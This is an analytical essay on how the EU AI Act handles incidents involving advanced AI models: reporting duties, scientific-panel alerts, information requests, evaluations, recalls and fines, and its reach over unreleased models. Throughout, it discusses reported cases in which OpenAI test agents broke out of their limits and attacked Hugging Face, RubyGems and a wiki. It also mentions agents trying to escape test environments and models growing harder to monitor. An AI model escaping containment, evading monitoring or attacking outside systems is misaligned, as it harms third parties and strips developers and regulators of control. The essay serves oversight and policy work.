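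The wiki case is difficult to classify. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown any measurable harm. OpenAI treated it as misalignment but handled the Hugging Face case as a conventional security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company's choice of label can therefore affect whether officials hear about an event. OpenAI has acknowledged that neither it nor other developers have a clear standard for reporting misalignment (Euronews, 2026). On 16 September the company announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

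### Near misses and unnoticed incidents

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories don't have to report near misses to the AI Office if no serious incident has occurred, however many near misses there are. They include near-miss data only when the data seem connected to a serious incident they are already reporting.

The list of harms leaves out the events that could give the most useful warning. OpenAI had two warnings in May and June, before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Neither involved a listed harm, so the company had no clear duty to report them, and officials had no chance to ask why testing was going ahead.

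*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition and counts events that could have caused harm as incidents too. Aviation has done the same for decades. International rules require investigators to examine serious near misses between aircraft. The aim is to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame, and one airline's report can help others avoid a crash.

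A broader definition would help only with events that somebody notices. Outside researchers discovered the agents on the German wiki, rather than OpenAI, its monitoring tools or the AI Office. It took four months to trace the RubyGems attack to OpenAI, even though many of the malicious packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address. The Code does require signatories to check media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases as well as their own records, and to give other people a way to report problems. These measures would have been more useful at RubyGems if its staff had known which company to contact.

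The EU's incident-reporting duty is wider than those in the United States. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". According to Wei and Heim, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025.

### Warnings from the scientific panel

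The scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert without waiting for an incident, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. It needs "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. A model might meet those conditions, for example, because it is as capable as the leading models despite using less training compute.

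The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's membership rules and procedures, including a limit of 60 members. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Scientific Panel Is Now Active* reports that the Commission had appointed all 60 by mid-June 2026. Members serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must come from EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, with no more than three from any one of these countries. Members cannot be employees of an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This rule makes their warnings more credible but excludes many of the people who know most about unreleased models.

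Any members of the panel can start work on an alert, but more than half of the panel must vote to send it. In a panel of 60, that means at least 31 people. The alert must give a contact point for the provider, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. It can include evidence that the members gathered themselves.

Panel members who need confidential information can ask the AI Office to demand it from the provider. At least a third of the panel must support the request, and the Office can refuse it if it finds it unnecessary or disproportionate. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office requests, but the rules provide no payment for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. Experts may therefore have to prepare these alerts in their spare time, which is a weakness in a system meant to provide independent warnings.

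The AI Office must evaluate each alert but does not have to intervene. It has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers over the provider or close the case. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start when it receives that information. The Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states, before taking action.

There is no public record of an alert so far. The panel may still have sent one, because the rules on publication mention opinions and recommendations but not alerts.

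Two weeks is quick for an administrative decision but slow for an attack like July's, which went from the first messages on the agents' board to the end of the break-in in less than a week. The panel also cannot see companies' internal records unless somebody provides them, so it could hardly have warned the Office about the attack in advance. An alert is more useful for a danger that outside researchers can demonstrate and that will last for months.

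### A concrete identifiable risk

The Act doesn't define "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The words suggest that the panel should be able to name the model, describe how it could cause harm and explain why the harm would matter to the EU as a whole.

Suppose a university team found a reliable way around a popular model's safeguards. Once these were bypassed, the model could break into a patient-record system that hospitals in twelve member states use, and the system's maker had no fix yet. That would very probably meet the test, because the panel could identify the model, the method and the likely victims. It would not have to wait for someone to attack a hospital.

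By contrast, suppose a survey found that most biologists expected AI to make bioterrorism easier within five years. The panel could not send an alert on this basis, even if it agreed with the forecast, because the survey would not link the risk to a particular model. It could still advise the AI Office about the danger in other ways.

Many real cases would fall in between. The UK AI Security Institute's network test, for example, found a dangerous ability in a specific model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but it did not show that customers could use that ability, because the safeguards were off. The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, so it could probably send an alert on this evidence, particularly if researchers also found a way around the safeguards.

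The other ground would be more useful for models that the compute threshold misses. If most panel members agreed that the protein-design model ESM3 belonged in the systemic-risk class, they could ask the AI Office to consider it. They would still have to show that it is a general-purpose model.

### EU rules for cyber, health and other emergencies

If a model contributed to a disaster, the AI Act would be only one of the laws that applied. The EU also has three main sets of emergency rules that depend on the harm, regardless of its cause.

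| Rules | Trigger | Who decides | What help follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive and the EU plan for cyber crises | Disruption that one member state cannot handle, or that has a significant impact on at least two | National authorities assess the incident; the Council's presidency can start the EU's political crisis procedure | Shared information, a coordinated response and specialist companies that help victims recover |
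| Regulation 2022/2371 on health threats | A serious threat, such as a disease or a chemical, that endangers public health at EU level | The Commission, after considering expert advice | Deployment of health experts, monitoring of shortages, and help with developing and buying medical supplies |
| Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union | A terrorist attack or a disaster that overwhelms a member state | The government of that state asks for help | Joint assistance, which can include other countries' civil-protection teams and armed forces |

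The NIS2 Directive covers organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health, water and cloud computing. An organisation must warn its national authorities within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. An incident can be significant if it is merely capable of causing severe disruption. Organisations can also report near misses voluntarily. Both provisions allow earlier warnings than the AI Act's definition does.

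The response to a large cyber incident follows a plan that the Council adopted in June 2025, often called the Cyber Blueprint. National crisis authorities share information through a network called EU-CyCLONe, and ministers become involved if the crisis needs political decisions. Countries can also ask for help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private security companies under contract to respond to major attacks. The plan would clearly have applied to the NotPetya attack of 2017.

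In a health crisis, national authorities or the Commission first send an alert through the EU's Early Warning and Response System. They can do so if a threat is unusual for the place and time or could cause many deaths, provided that it may affect more than one country and need a joint response. The Commission can then recognise a public health emergency at Union level if there is a significant risk that the disease will spread across borders, even if it has not yet done so. Both steps depend on someone detecting the disease. If a terrorist group released a pathogen at an airport, infected passengers could be in a dozen countries before doctors saw enough unusual cases to raise the alarm.

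The solidarity clause in Article 222 is a last resort. In principle it also covers preventing terrorist threats, but under the Council's procedure a government may invoke it only after using the other means available and finding that the crisis clearly overwhelms it. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France invoked the EU's mutual defence clause instead. No government used Article 222 during the Covid-19 pandemic.

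The main advantage of these rules is that officials can act without first establishing whether AI was involved. If an AI agent locked patient records in three countries, the hospitals would have to warn their authorities within a day, even if they did not know who or what had attacked them. The model's provider would have longer, because its deadline under the Code would start only when it learned of the model's role, which might take a forensic investigation.

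The disadvantage of these rules is that emergency powers over health or cyber crises do not let the Commission take the model off the market. It would need the AI Act for that. A national cyber authority that finds signs of an AI agent in an attack should therefore tell the AI Office immediately, so that officials can ask the provider to stop the agent while others repair the damage.

### A proposal to act before harm is certain

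*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide when an AI incident needs an international response. Under the proposal, which has no legal force, officials would work through eight criteria and reach one of three results. "Escalate" means that countries should coordinate a response, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is needed.

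Three kinds of event lead straight to escalation, even without confirmed harm: a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone steals a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. The World Health Organization's rules provide a precedent, requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, give two reasons for acting so early. The time to intervene may be short, and no single organisation can see the whole path to harm. For example, a provider might discover that a customer has received detailed help with a pathogen, but it cannot see what the customer does in a laboratory. If the provider had to wait for evidence of harm before reporting the conversation, that evidence would probably come from the news, too late to prevent the harm.

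Gomez and colleagues criticise the AI Act because its definition of a serious incident generally requires harm to have occurred. The Code partly answers this criticism by requiring signatories to report the theft of model weights within five days, even if the thief has not yet used them. It has no equivalent rule for weapons assistance or loss of control, so a signatory that observed either would have a clear reporting deadline only if the event also involved a serious cybersecurity breach or one of the harms listed in the Act.

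Another objection is that the Act treats incidents one at a time. A company could have ten small break-ins with the same cause, none of them serious enough to report. Under the proposal, officials would assess related incidents as a group. The EU's digital resilience rules for finance already take a similar approach, requiring firms to combine incidents with the same root cause.

The financial rules also use numbers where the AI Act uses words such as "serious". The thresholds that Gomez and colleagues cite include a duration of more than 24 hours, more than 100,000 affected clients and an impact in at least two member states. RubyGems closed its sign-ups for four days, which would exceed the 24-hour threshold. Such thresholds would make it harder for companies to argue that a large AI incident was too minor to report, though they would not suit every incident.

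The researchers tried their criteria on ten cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had an identifiable role, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, and were harder to apply to gradual harms. But the test was small and the researchers chose the cases themselves, so it cannot show how often the criteria would raise false alarms.

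### The Hugging Face attack under the eight criteria

The July attack is not among the ten cases. The answers below are an interpretation of how the criteria apply to what OpenAI and METR have disclosed.

| Criterion | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Was AI a cause? | Yes. AI agents carried out the attack |
| Is the case outside the scope, for example because it is military? | No |
| Did it involve weapons assistance, stolen weights or loss of developer control? | Disputable. The agents acted outside OpenAI's control, but the company could still shut them down |
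| Does it share a cause with earlier incidents? | Probably, with RubyGems and the German wiki |
| Was the harm severe or catastrophic? | Probably not. The agents obtained passwords, keys and private code |
| Did containing it require international coordination? | Apparently not. The companies stopped it themselves |
| Did it cause irreversible harm that affected other countries? | Probably not. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it released |
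| Was it a near miss that revealed a wider problem? | Yes. Agents from other developers have also attacked real companies during tests |

The result depends mainly on what "loss of developer control" means. If it means the developer can no longer stop its model, OpenAI never lost control, and the attack would probably lead to an alert because of the last criterion. If it also includes agents that break their developer's limits without the developer noticing, the attack would require immediate escalation. One of the ten cases involved strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent and led only to an alert, so the researchers do not seem to treat every misaligned agent as out of control.

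The broader meaning seems better for agents that can attack other companies' computers, because the ability to shut down a model protects nobody while its developer is unaware that anything is wrong, as OpenAI was during the attack.

The broader meaning could also have required OpenAI to report the May warning, about six weeks before the attack. The AI Office could then have asked how the company would isolate the agents in later tests. It is impossible to know whether the answers would have prevented the attack. A company is also unlikely to report a warning that its staff do not recognise.

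A trigger this broad would also produce many false alarms. When Anthropic scanned its own records, it flagged millions for closer review, far more than the AI Office's small evaluation unit could investigate. If companies had to report every agent that briefly exceeded its instructions, officials might overlook the few reports that mattered.

Gomez and colleagues suggest a different approach for harms that occur continuously, such as the psychological effects of chatbots. Officials would establish a normal rate and respond to abnormal changes, much as banks monitor losses from fraud. The AI Office could extend this idea to near misses by asking companies for regular totals instead of a report on each event. Suppose agents tried to leave their test environment in 20 of every million runs in March and 200 of every million in May. No single attempt might deserve a report, but the tenfold increase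 would justify asking the company what had changed in its training.

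## What the Commission can do, from information request to recall

The AI Office can start by sending a company written questions to find out why its agents are trying to escape more often. The AI Act also lets the Commission test the model, ask the company to take it off the EU market, and impose fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these powers as "designed to escalate in sequence", but the Commission can skip some of the steps.

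### Information requests and structured dialogue

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance, even if it does not suspect a breach. The European Commission's official online text of *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

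The Act sets no standard deadline. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed procedure and requires the Commission to consider the provider's interests when setting a deadline. A provider can ask for more time, but must give reasons before the deadline passes.

The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting information, access to a model or a change to it. This is a formal version of the technical compliance dialogues the Office already prefers. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce a risk during talks about possible measures, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour, without a finding that they broke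 the law.

A deal in which a company makes binding commitments could protect the public much sooner than a long dispute. Its effectiveness depends on the details, because a promise to monitor every test that involves internet access would be easier to enforce than a promise to "strengthen monitoring". If the company breaks a binding commitment, the Commission can reopen a case it had closed.

### Testing the model

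The AI Office can evaluate a model if the provider's answers do not show whether it complies with the Act. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate a danger at Union level, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. In both cases, the European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to consult the AI Board first, though it does not need the Board's consent. The Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), so an urgent case would need a consultation between meetings.

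The Act allows the Commission to request access through an API (a connection that lets software send requests to the model) or by other suitable means, including source code. The implementing regulation lets officials ask for access to the model's weights and the computers that host it, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. They can have the same access as the provider's own employees.

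A test through the public service shows only what the model does with its safeguards on. With deeper access, officials could also find out what an attacker might achieve after bypassing those safeguards. The Commission can make a provider switch off logs that would record the evaluation, so that the provider cannot use them to learn the test questions.

The Commission can have independent experts do the testing. It must check whether they have had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months, and a provider can object if it thinks an expert is not independent. The experts must keep the provider's secrets.

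### What "serious and substantiated concern" covers

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate", only one of which has a further condition (European Commission, *Article 93*).

| Point | What the Commission can request | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and EU representatives | None |
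| (b) | Measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation has led to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU as a whole |
| (c) | Restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it | None |

"Serious and substantiated concern" is a standard of evidence that requires less than proof. The concern must be about a grave danger and rest on facts, at least some of which must come from an evaluation. The Commission does not have to show that anyone has been harmed or that the provider has broken the law, and the Act does not set a minimum probability of harm or number of victims.

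If testers with an ordinary customer's access got a model to take over a copy of a hospital network in three of ten attempts, the result would probably justify a request for better safeguards. A dozen news reports about a similar model would not, because none of them is an evaluation. If the testers succeeded only once in 200 attempts, lawyers could argue either way. A numerical limit would settle that argument faster if it also specified the test conditions.

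Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk, so the Commission cannot use point (a) to request a better risk assessment from a provider whose assessment is poor. It has to evaluate the model and use point (b) instead, or seek a fine for the breach.

Article 93 sets a looser written condition for the harshest measures, in point (c), than for a request for better safeguards. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says these measures are for "serious cases", but Article 93 does not contain this limit. The limit still applies in practice because EU measures must be proportionate, and a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a recall as for a new safeguard. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) also presents market removal as a way to enforce providers' obligations, which suggests that the Commission should be able to name an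 obligation the provider has not met.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

A restriction could limit a model to vetted customers or remove its ability to use certain tools. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the definitions are easy to adapt to models. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also requires products already supplied to be returned, taken out of service or disabled. The two differ little for a closed model, because customers lose the model as soon as the provider switches off their access.

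All three are formally requests. A provider that refuses can be fined, but Article 93 does not let the Commission block the model. The recital also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance law. Under that law, officials must state their grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, although they can act first in an emergency.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence points to a breach on first examination (a prima facie finding of infringement). The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing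 Act*.

The power to order interim measures is potentially the Commission's most useful in a fast-moving crisis, but it may also be the easiest to challenge. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act do not mention interim measures, and the Act authorised the Commission only to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and proceedings. A provider could argue that an order to keep its model off the market exceeds that authority.

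### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request for information properly, refuses access to a model or does not carry out a requested measure. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

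Christoph also gives a lower maximum fine, 1% or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single maximum for all four grounds, so a company cannot lower its maximum fine by refusing to cooperate.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes, and can ask to see the evidence in the file. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the breach to act. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

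The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is the closest guide to how long a case might take. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X that December. It fined X €120 million two years later.

| Step | Minimum time for the provider | Likely total time |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Set case by case | Several weeks to a few months |
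| Structured dialogue | None | Weeks or months |
| Evaluation | Set case by case | One to several months |
| Request for safeguards or market removal | Normally ten working days to reply | One to several months after the evaluation |
| Interim measure | None in an emergency | Days or weeks |
| Fine | 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings | One to two years or more |

The last column gives rough estimates, since the Commission has publicly used only the first of these powers. An evaluation could be quick if officials already had a suitable test, but METR's study of AI research at Anthropic took 11 weeks even with the company's cooperation.

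### The enforcement record so far

When the Commission requests information from a provider, it is not accusing the provider of a breach. Opening proceedings starts a case that could lead to a fine, but the Commission finds a breach only in its final decision. It can also test a model or request changes without opening proceedings. News reports often call any of these steps an "investigation".

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, went to more than 30 providers. One set of questions covered safety and security, and the other mainly covered copyright and transparency. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Most of the requests reportedly went to companies not already in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did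 not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

On 11 September, after researchers linked OpenAI's agents to the RubyGems attack, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised recall publicly over a specific incident. The Commission did not announce any steps towards a recall.

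*KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported that, by 9 October, the Commission had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks by their agents. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The formal step was a request for information, although the article's headline says that the EU "investigates" the companies. On the same day, the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, model monitoring, and AI systems that help to build their successors, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

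In November the Commission asked both companies for more details. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December, nearly five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had not announced any proceedings or found either company in breach. OpenAI had released two more powerful models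 in that time.

The attacks on RubyGems and Hugging Face, and the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, took place before the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August. The duties already applied, but the companies could argue that a fine would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued after that date, such as an inadequate risk assessment left uncorrected. In any proceedings, it would also have to deal with the Act's exemption for research.

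### Too few staff and too little independent information

The AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July, including 38 in its safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Stan put the evaluation unit at 36. On either figure, the safety team has only about one person for each provider that received a request in August.

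Few of those providers make frontier models, so the Office can concentrate its staff on them. Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI told Soares that the Office should focus on the companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. But a single evaluation could occupy much of the team if officials had to build new tests, study the company's records and answer its lawyers. Evaluating two companies at once, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, might leave almost nobody to examine a third company's new model.

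The Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In March, before its powers began, an official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, including the training data summary that the Act requires (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Office can now demand answers and fine companies for misleading ones, but it must first discover that the answers are misleading.

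A company could report its test results truthfully but leave out a trial in which its agents escaped. Officials who did not know about the trial would not think to ask about it. The Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which might help. Its power to request employee-level access could also let it check some records itself, but checking every answer this way would take far more people than it has.

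### Downloaded models and models that run abroad

A recall works poorly for open-weight models because the provider cannot disable existing copies and other websites may keep hosting the weights. The Commission could still slow the spread of a new model by acting within hours or days of its release, but an evaluation would probably take longer.

The provider of a closed model can cut off every customer, but a request to leave the EU market would not oblige it to cut off customers elsewhere. An attacker outside the EU could still use the model against a hospital in France, while the hospital's security staff would have lost a tool that could help them find flaws in their systems before the attacker did. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, two models that could help defenders as well as attackers.

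Against cross-border attacks, better safeguards may protect Europeans more than withdrawing the model from the EU market, provided the company applies them worldwide. Many companies would probably do so to avoid maintaining a separate European version. Withdrawal makes more sense if the main danger comes from use inside the EU, such as an unreliable model controlling European infrastructure. Even then, the Commission would have to give operators time to replace the model, because switching it off suddenly could cause an accident.

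The Commission's threat to withdraw a model from the EU market can be effective even if the Commission never carries it out, because the market is large and a company may accept strict safeguards worldwide to stay in it. The threat is weakest against a developer that earns little in Europe or gives its model away.

### The American order of June 2026

The US government has shown how quickly a state can remove a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

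Anthropic is an American company, so the US government has much more direct control over it than the Commission does. The Commission can ask Anthropic to leave the EU market, but it cannot use American export law or stop the company from running a model in the United States. Its nearest equivalent to action under that law is an interim measure, which it could also adopt quickly but which would apply only in the EU.

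The EU's procedure protects companies more clearly than the American one. The Commission needs evidence of a probable breach even for an emergency order, and a company can challenge the order in court. Lawfare describes the American arrangement as a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. The power to act within hours helps a government stop an attack, but it also makes serious mistakes easier to make.

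Cornelißen uses the June case to warn European software developers that they could suddenly lose access to a model, and advises them to make it easy to switch to another. The same preparation would make it easier for the Commission to withdraw a model, because fewer hospitals and businesses would depend on it.

### Proposals for more capacity

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to the safety team, the team would double. According to Christoph, the policy organisation Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

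In November, Pour Demain joined The Future Society and CeSIA in an open letter to EU leaders. Uuk reports that two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also supported it. The letter calls on the Commission to follow its information requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. It also calls for the EU to be able to check companies' statements about things like training compute and test results. The second proposal is probably more urgent, because a fine or recall is hard to defend in court if most of the evidence is the company's own description of its model.

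EU teams could also work permanently inside the laboratories, much as the American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants. A resident team might have noticed the warnings before the Hugging Face attack and asked why OpenAI was continuing the test. But most of the laboratories are outside the EU, and Article 92 provides for access to evaluate a particular model, not a permanent presence. A resident team would therefore probably need the company's agreement, and perhaps the American government's.

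Cost is a fairly weak objection to hiring more staff. If each post cost €150,000 a year, 160 people would cost €24 million a year, which is small compared with the roughly $10 billion in losses from NotPetya. Recruitment is a harder problem, because people who can test frontier models can usually earn much more at the companies that build them.

Companies have good reason to worry about secrecy. Each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone a thief could bribe or hack. Switching off logs during an evaluation protects the test questions but could make a theft harder to detect. The implementing regulation requires outside experts to maintain security protocols, and officials could reduce the risk further by testing the most sensitive models on the provider's own computers instead of taking a copy.

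Relations with the United States may be the largest political obstacle. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Most frontier providers are American, so even a well-founded AI Act fine could provoke a similar response. A request for specific safeguards, backed by test results that American officials could check, would be harder to portray as a tax on American companies.

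## Whether the EU can act on a model that is still being tested

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models apply to their providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. The model that drove most of July's attack on Hugging Face had never been on any market. Andrš (2026) asks in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* whether the AI Act covers such models.

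The most dangerous version of a model may be one that nobody outside the company can use. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Developers also switch off safeguards for some tests, as OpenAI did in July.

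Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act lets the EU intervene while a model is still being tested. Christoph Winter, who edits the commentary that includes Pistillo's chapter, told the Institute for Law & AI that many of the most important provisions on frontier AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

### The argument against EU reach

The argument has four premises:

1. Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". For AI systems it also mentions "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, but it leaves those words out for models.
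2. Article 3 defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market. That means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity".
3. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models in "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".
4. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on models "prior to their being placed on the market".

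If all four hold, an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose model, its developer is not its provider, and the Commission has no breach to investigate. Zhang Ying combines the three definitions this way in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), though she accepts that there is real room for interpretation. She thinks lawmakers pictured a finished product, whereas developers keep retraining existing models. Constantin also reports that lawyers think the research exemption covers testing.

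Gianmarco Gori, the Brussels legal researcher, is more cautious. He told Soares that the AI Act is "product legislation", and that using its powers on unreleased models raises "complex interpretive questions" on which experts have not reached a consensus. Ordinary EU product law favours the narrow reading. The Commission's general guide to that law says that a product made for the manufacturer's own use is normally not on the market.

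### The argument for EU reach

The Commission believes that providers' duties start well before a model is released. Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the most advanced models. The word "development" would add little if the duties began only at release. Article 52 supports this reading because it requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, which may be before training begins.

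Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land), and providers must manage systemic risks throughout that lifecycle. The guidelines are non-binding, but the Commission intends to follow them in enforcement. According to Constantin, the Commission asked in its first information requests whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, which is largely a question about testing.

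Article 55 does not settle the dispute, because it applies only to providers of general-purpose models. OpenAI is already a provider because of the models it sells, but it could argue that its duties cover only those models.

Pistillo's main argument concerns how companies use their own models internally. Under Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, when a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Frontier companies often do this before release, because a model needs tools and access to computers to be useful to their staff. On this reading, the testing exemption ends when employees start using the model for their work. Pistillo adds that the narrow reading is strange because the Act could cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable internal models.

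This argument's weakness is that a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo uses that rule to reject a broad reading of a different recital, on scientific research. A provider could use it against Recital 97, because Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope, mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems.

Those who think the EU can act can also argue that the exemption ends when a test affects the outside world. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the Act, Article 2(8) adds, "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." The agents in July did reach real computers. But the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules. This definition fits a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool better than an agent escaping from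 a test.

Andrš warns that companies "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope". That is good advice because the Commission may act on its own reading of the law, although it is less certain that the Commission would win in court.

### Does harm in the EU bring a foreign test under the Act?

The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that the Act covers foreign companies that place models on the EU market, but the Act has no general rule that it applies whenever a model causes harm in the EU. In competition law, by contrast, the Court of Justice has let the Commission act against conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU.

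The closest equivalent in the AI Act covers foreign providers of AI systems whose output is "used in the Union". Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) warns that this could include the provider of a system whose output someone merely shares on social media in the EU. The briefing also cites the Commission's transparency guidelines, under which incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not by itself trigger the transparency duties.

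The clause is hard to apply to a hacking agent. The commands it runs on a Belgian server have an effect in Belgium, but it is doubtful that anyone there "uses" them. The clause also covers only systems, and the Act imposes few requirements on most systems that are not high-risk. To apply Article 55, the Commission would still have to show that the model inside the system was on the EU market.

### Four test cases

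The table compares the narrow reading, under which duties begin at release, with the broad one, under which they begin with training or internal use. It assumes that the developers in the first three cases already sell other advanced models in the EU.

| Case | Powers on the narrow reading | Powers on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model harms an EU firm during a test in the United States | Questions about the company's released models only | Information, evaluation and a request for safeguards, if the Commission can link the model to the EU market |
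| An early version of a model later sold in the EU causes harm | All powers, but only over duties from release onwards | All powers, including over failures during development |
| A company uses a model only internally, for AI research | None over that model | Information, evaluation and a request for safeguards, if the use counts as use in the EU |
| The developer has no EU business | None | None |

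Suppose a company in California tests a model that it never plans to release, and the model breaks into a Belgian firm's computers. The definition excludes research models "before they are placed on the market", which could mean only models that a company plans to release. The Commission could then argue that the exclusion does not cover this model, but it would still have to explain how the company had placed the model on the market.

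The Commission could more easily investigate a released model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, took part in July's attack. If it was available in the EU at the time, Article 2(8) did not exempt the tests on it, because the exemption covers only testing before release. The Commission could therefore ask how OpenAI isolated and monitored GPT-5.6 Sol without first deciding whether the Act covers the research model. It could not use those findings to fine OpenAI for failures that concerned only the research model.

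Even on the broad reading, the strongest market measures would achieve little, because there would be nothing to withdraw or recall. A request for safeguards would be more useful. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could require a company to limit internet access until it fixes its safety problems. He also warned that a company can say it has shut down one model and moved to another. A safeguard would therefore work better if it covered the company's test environment, not just one model.

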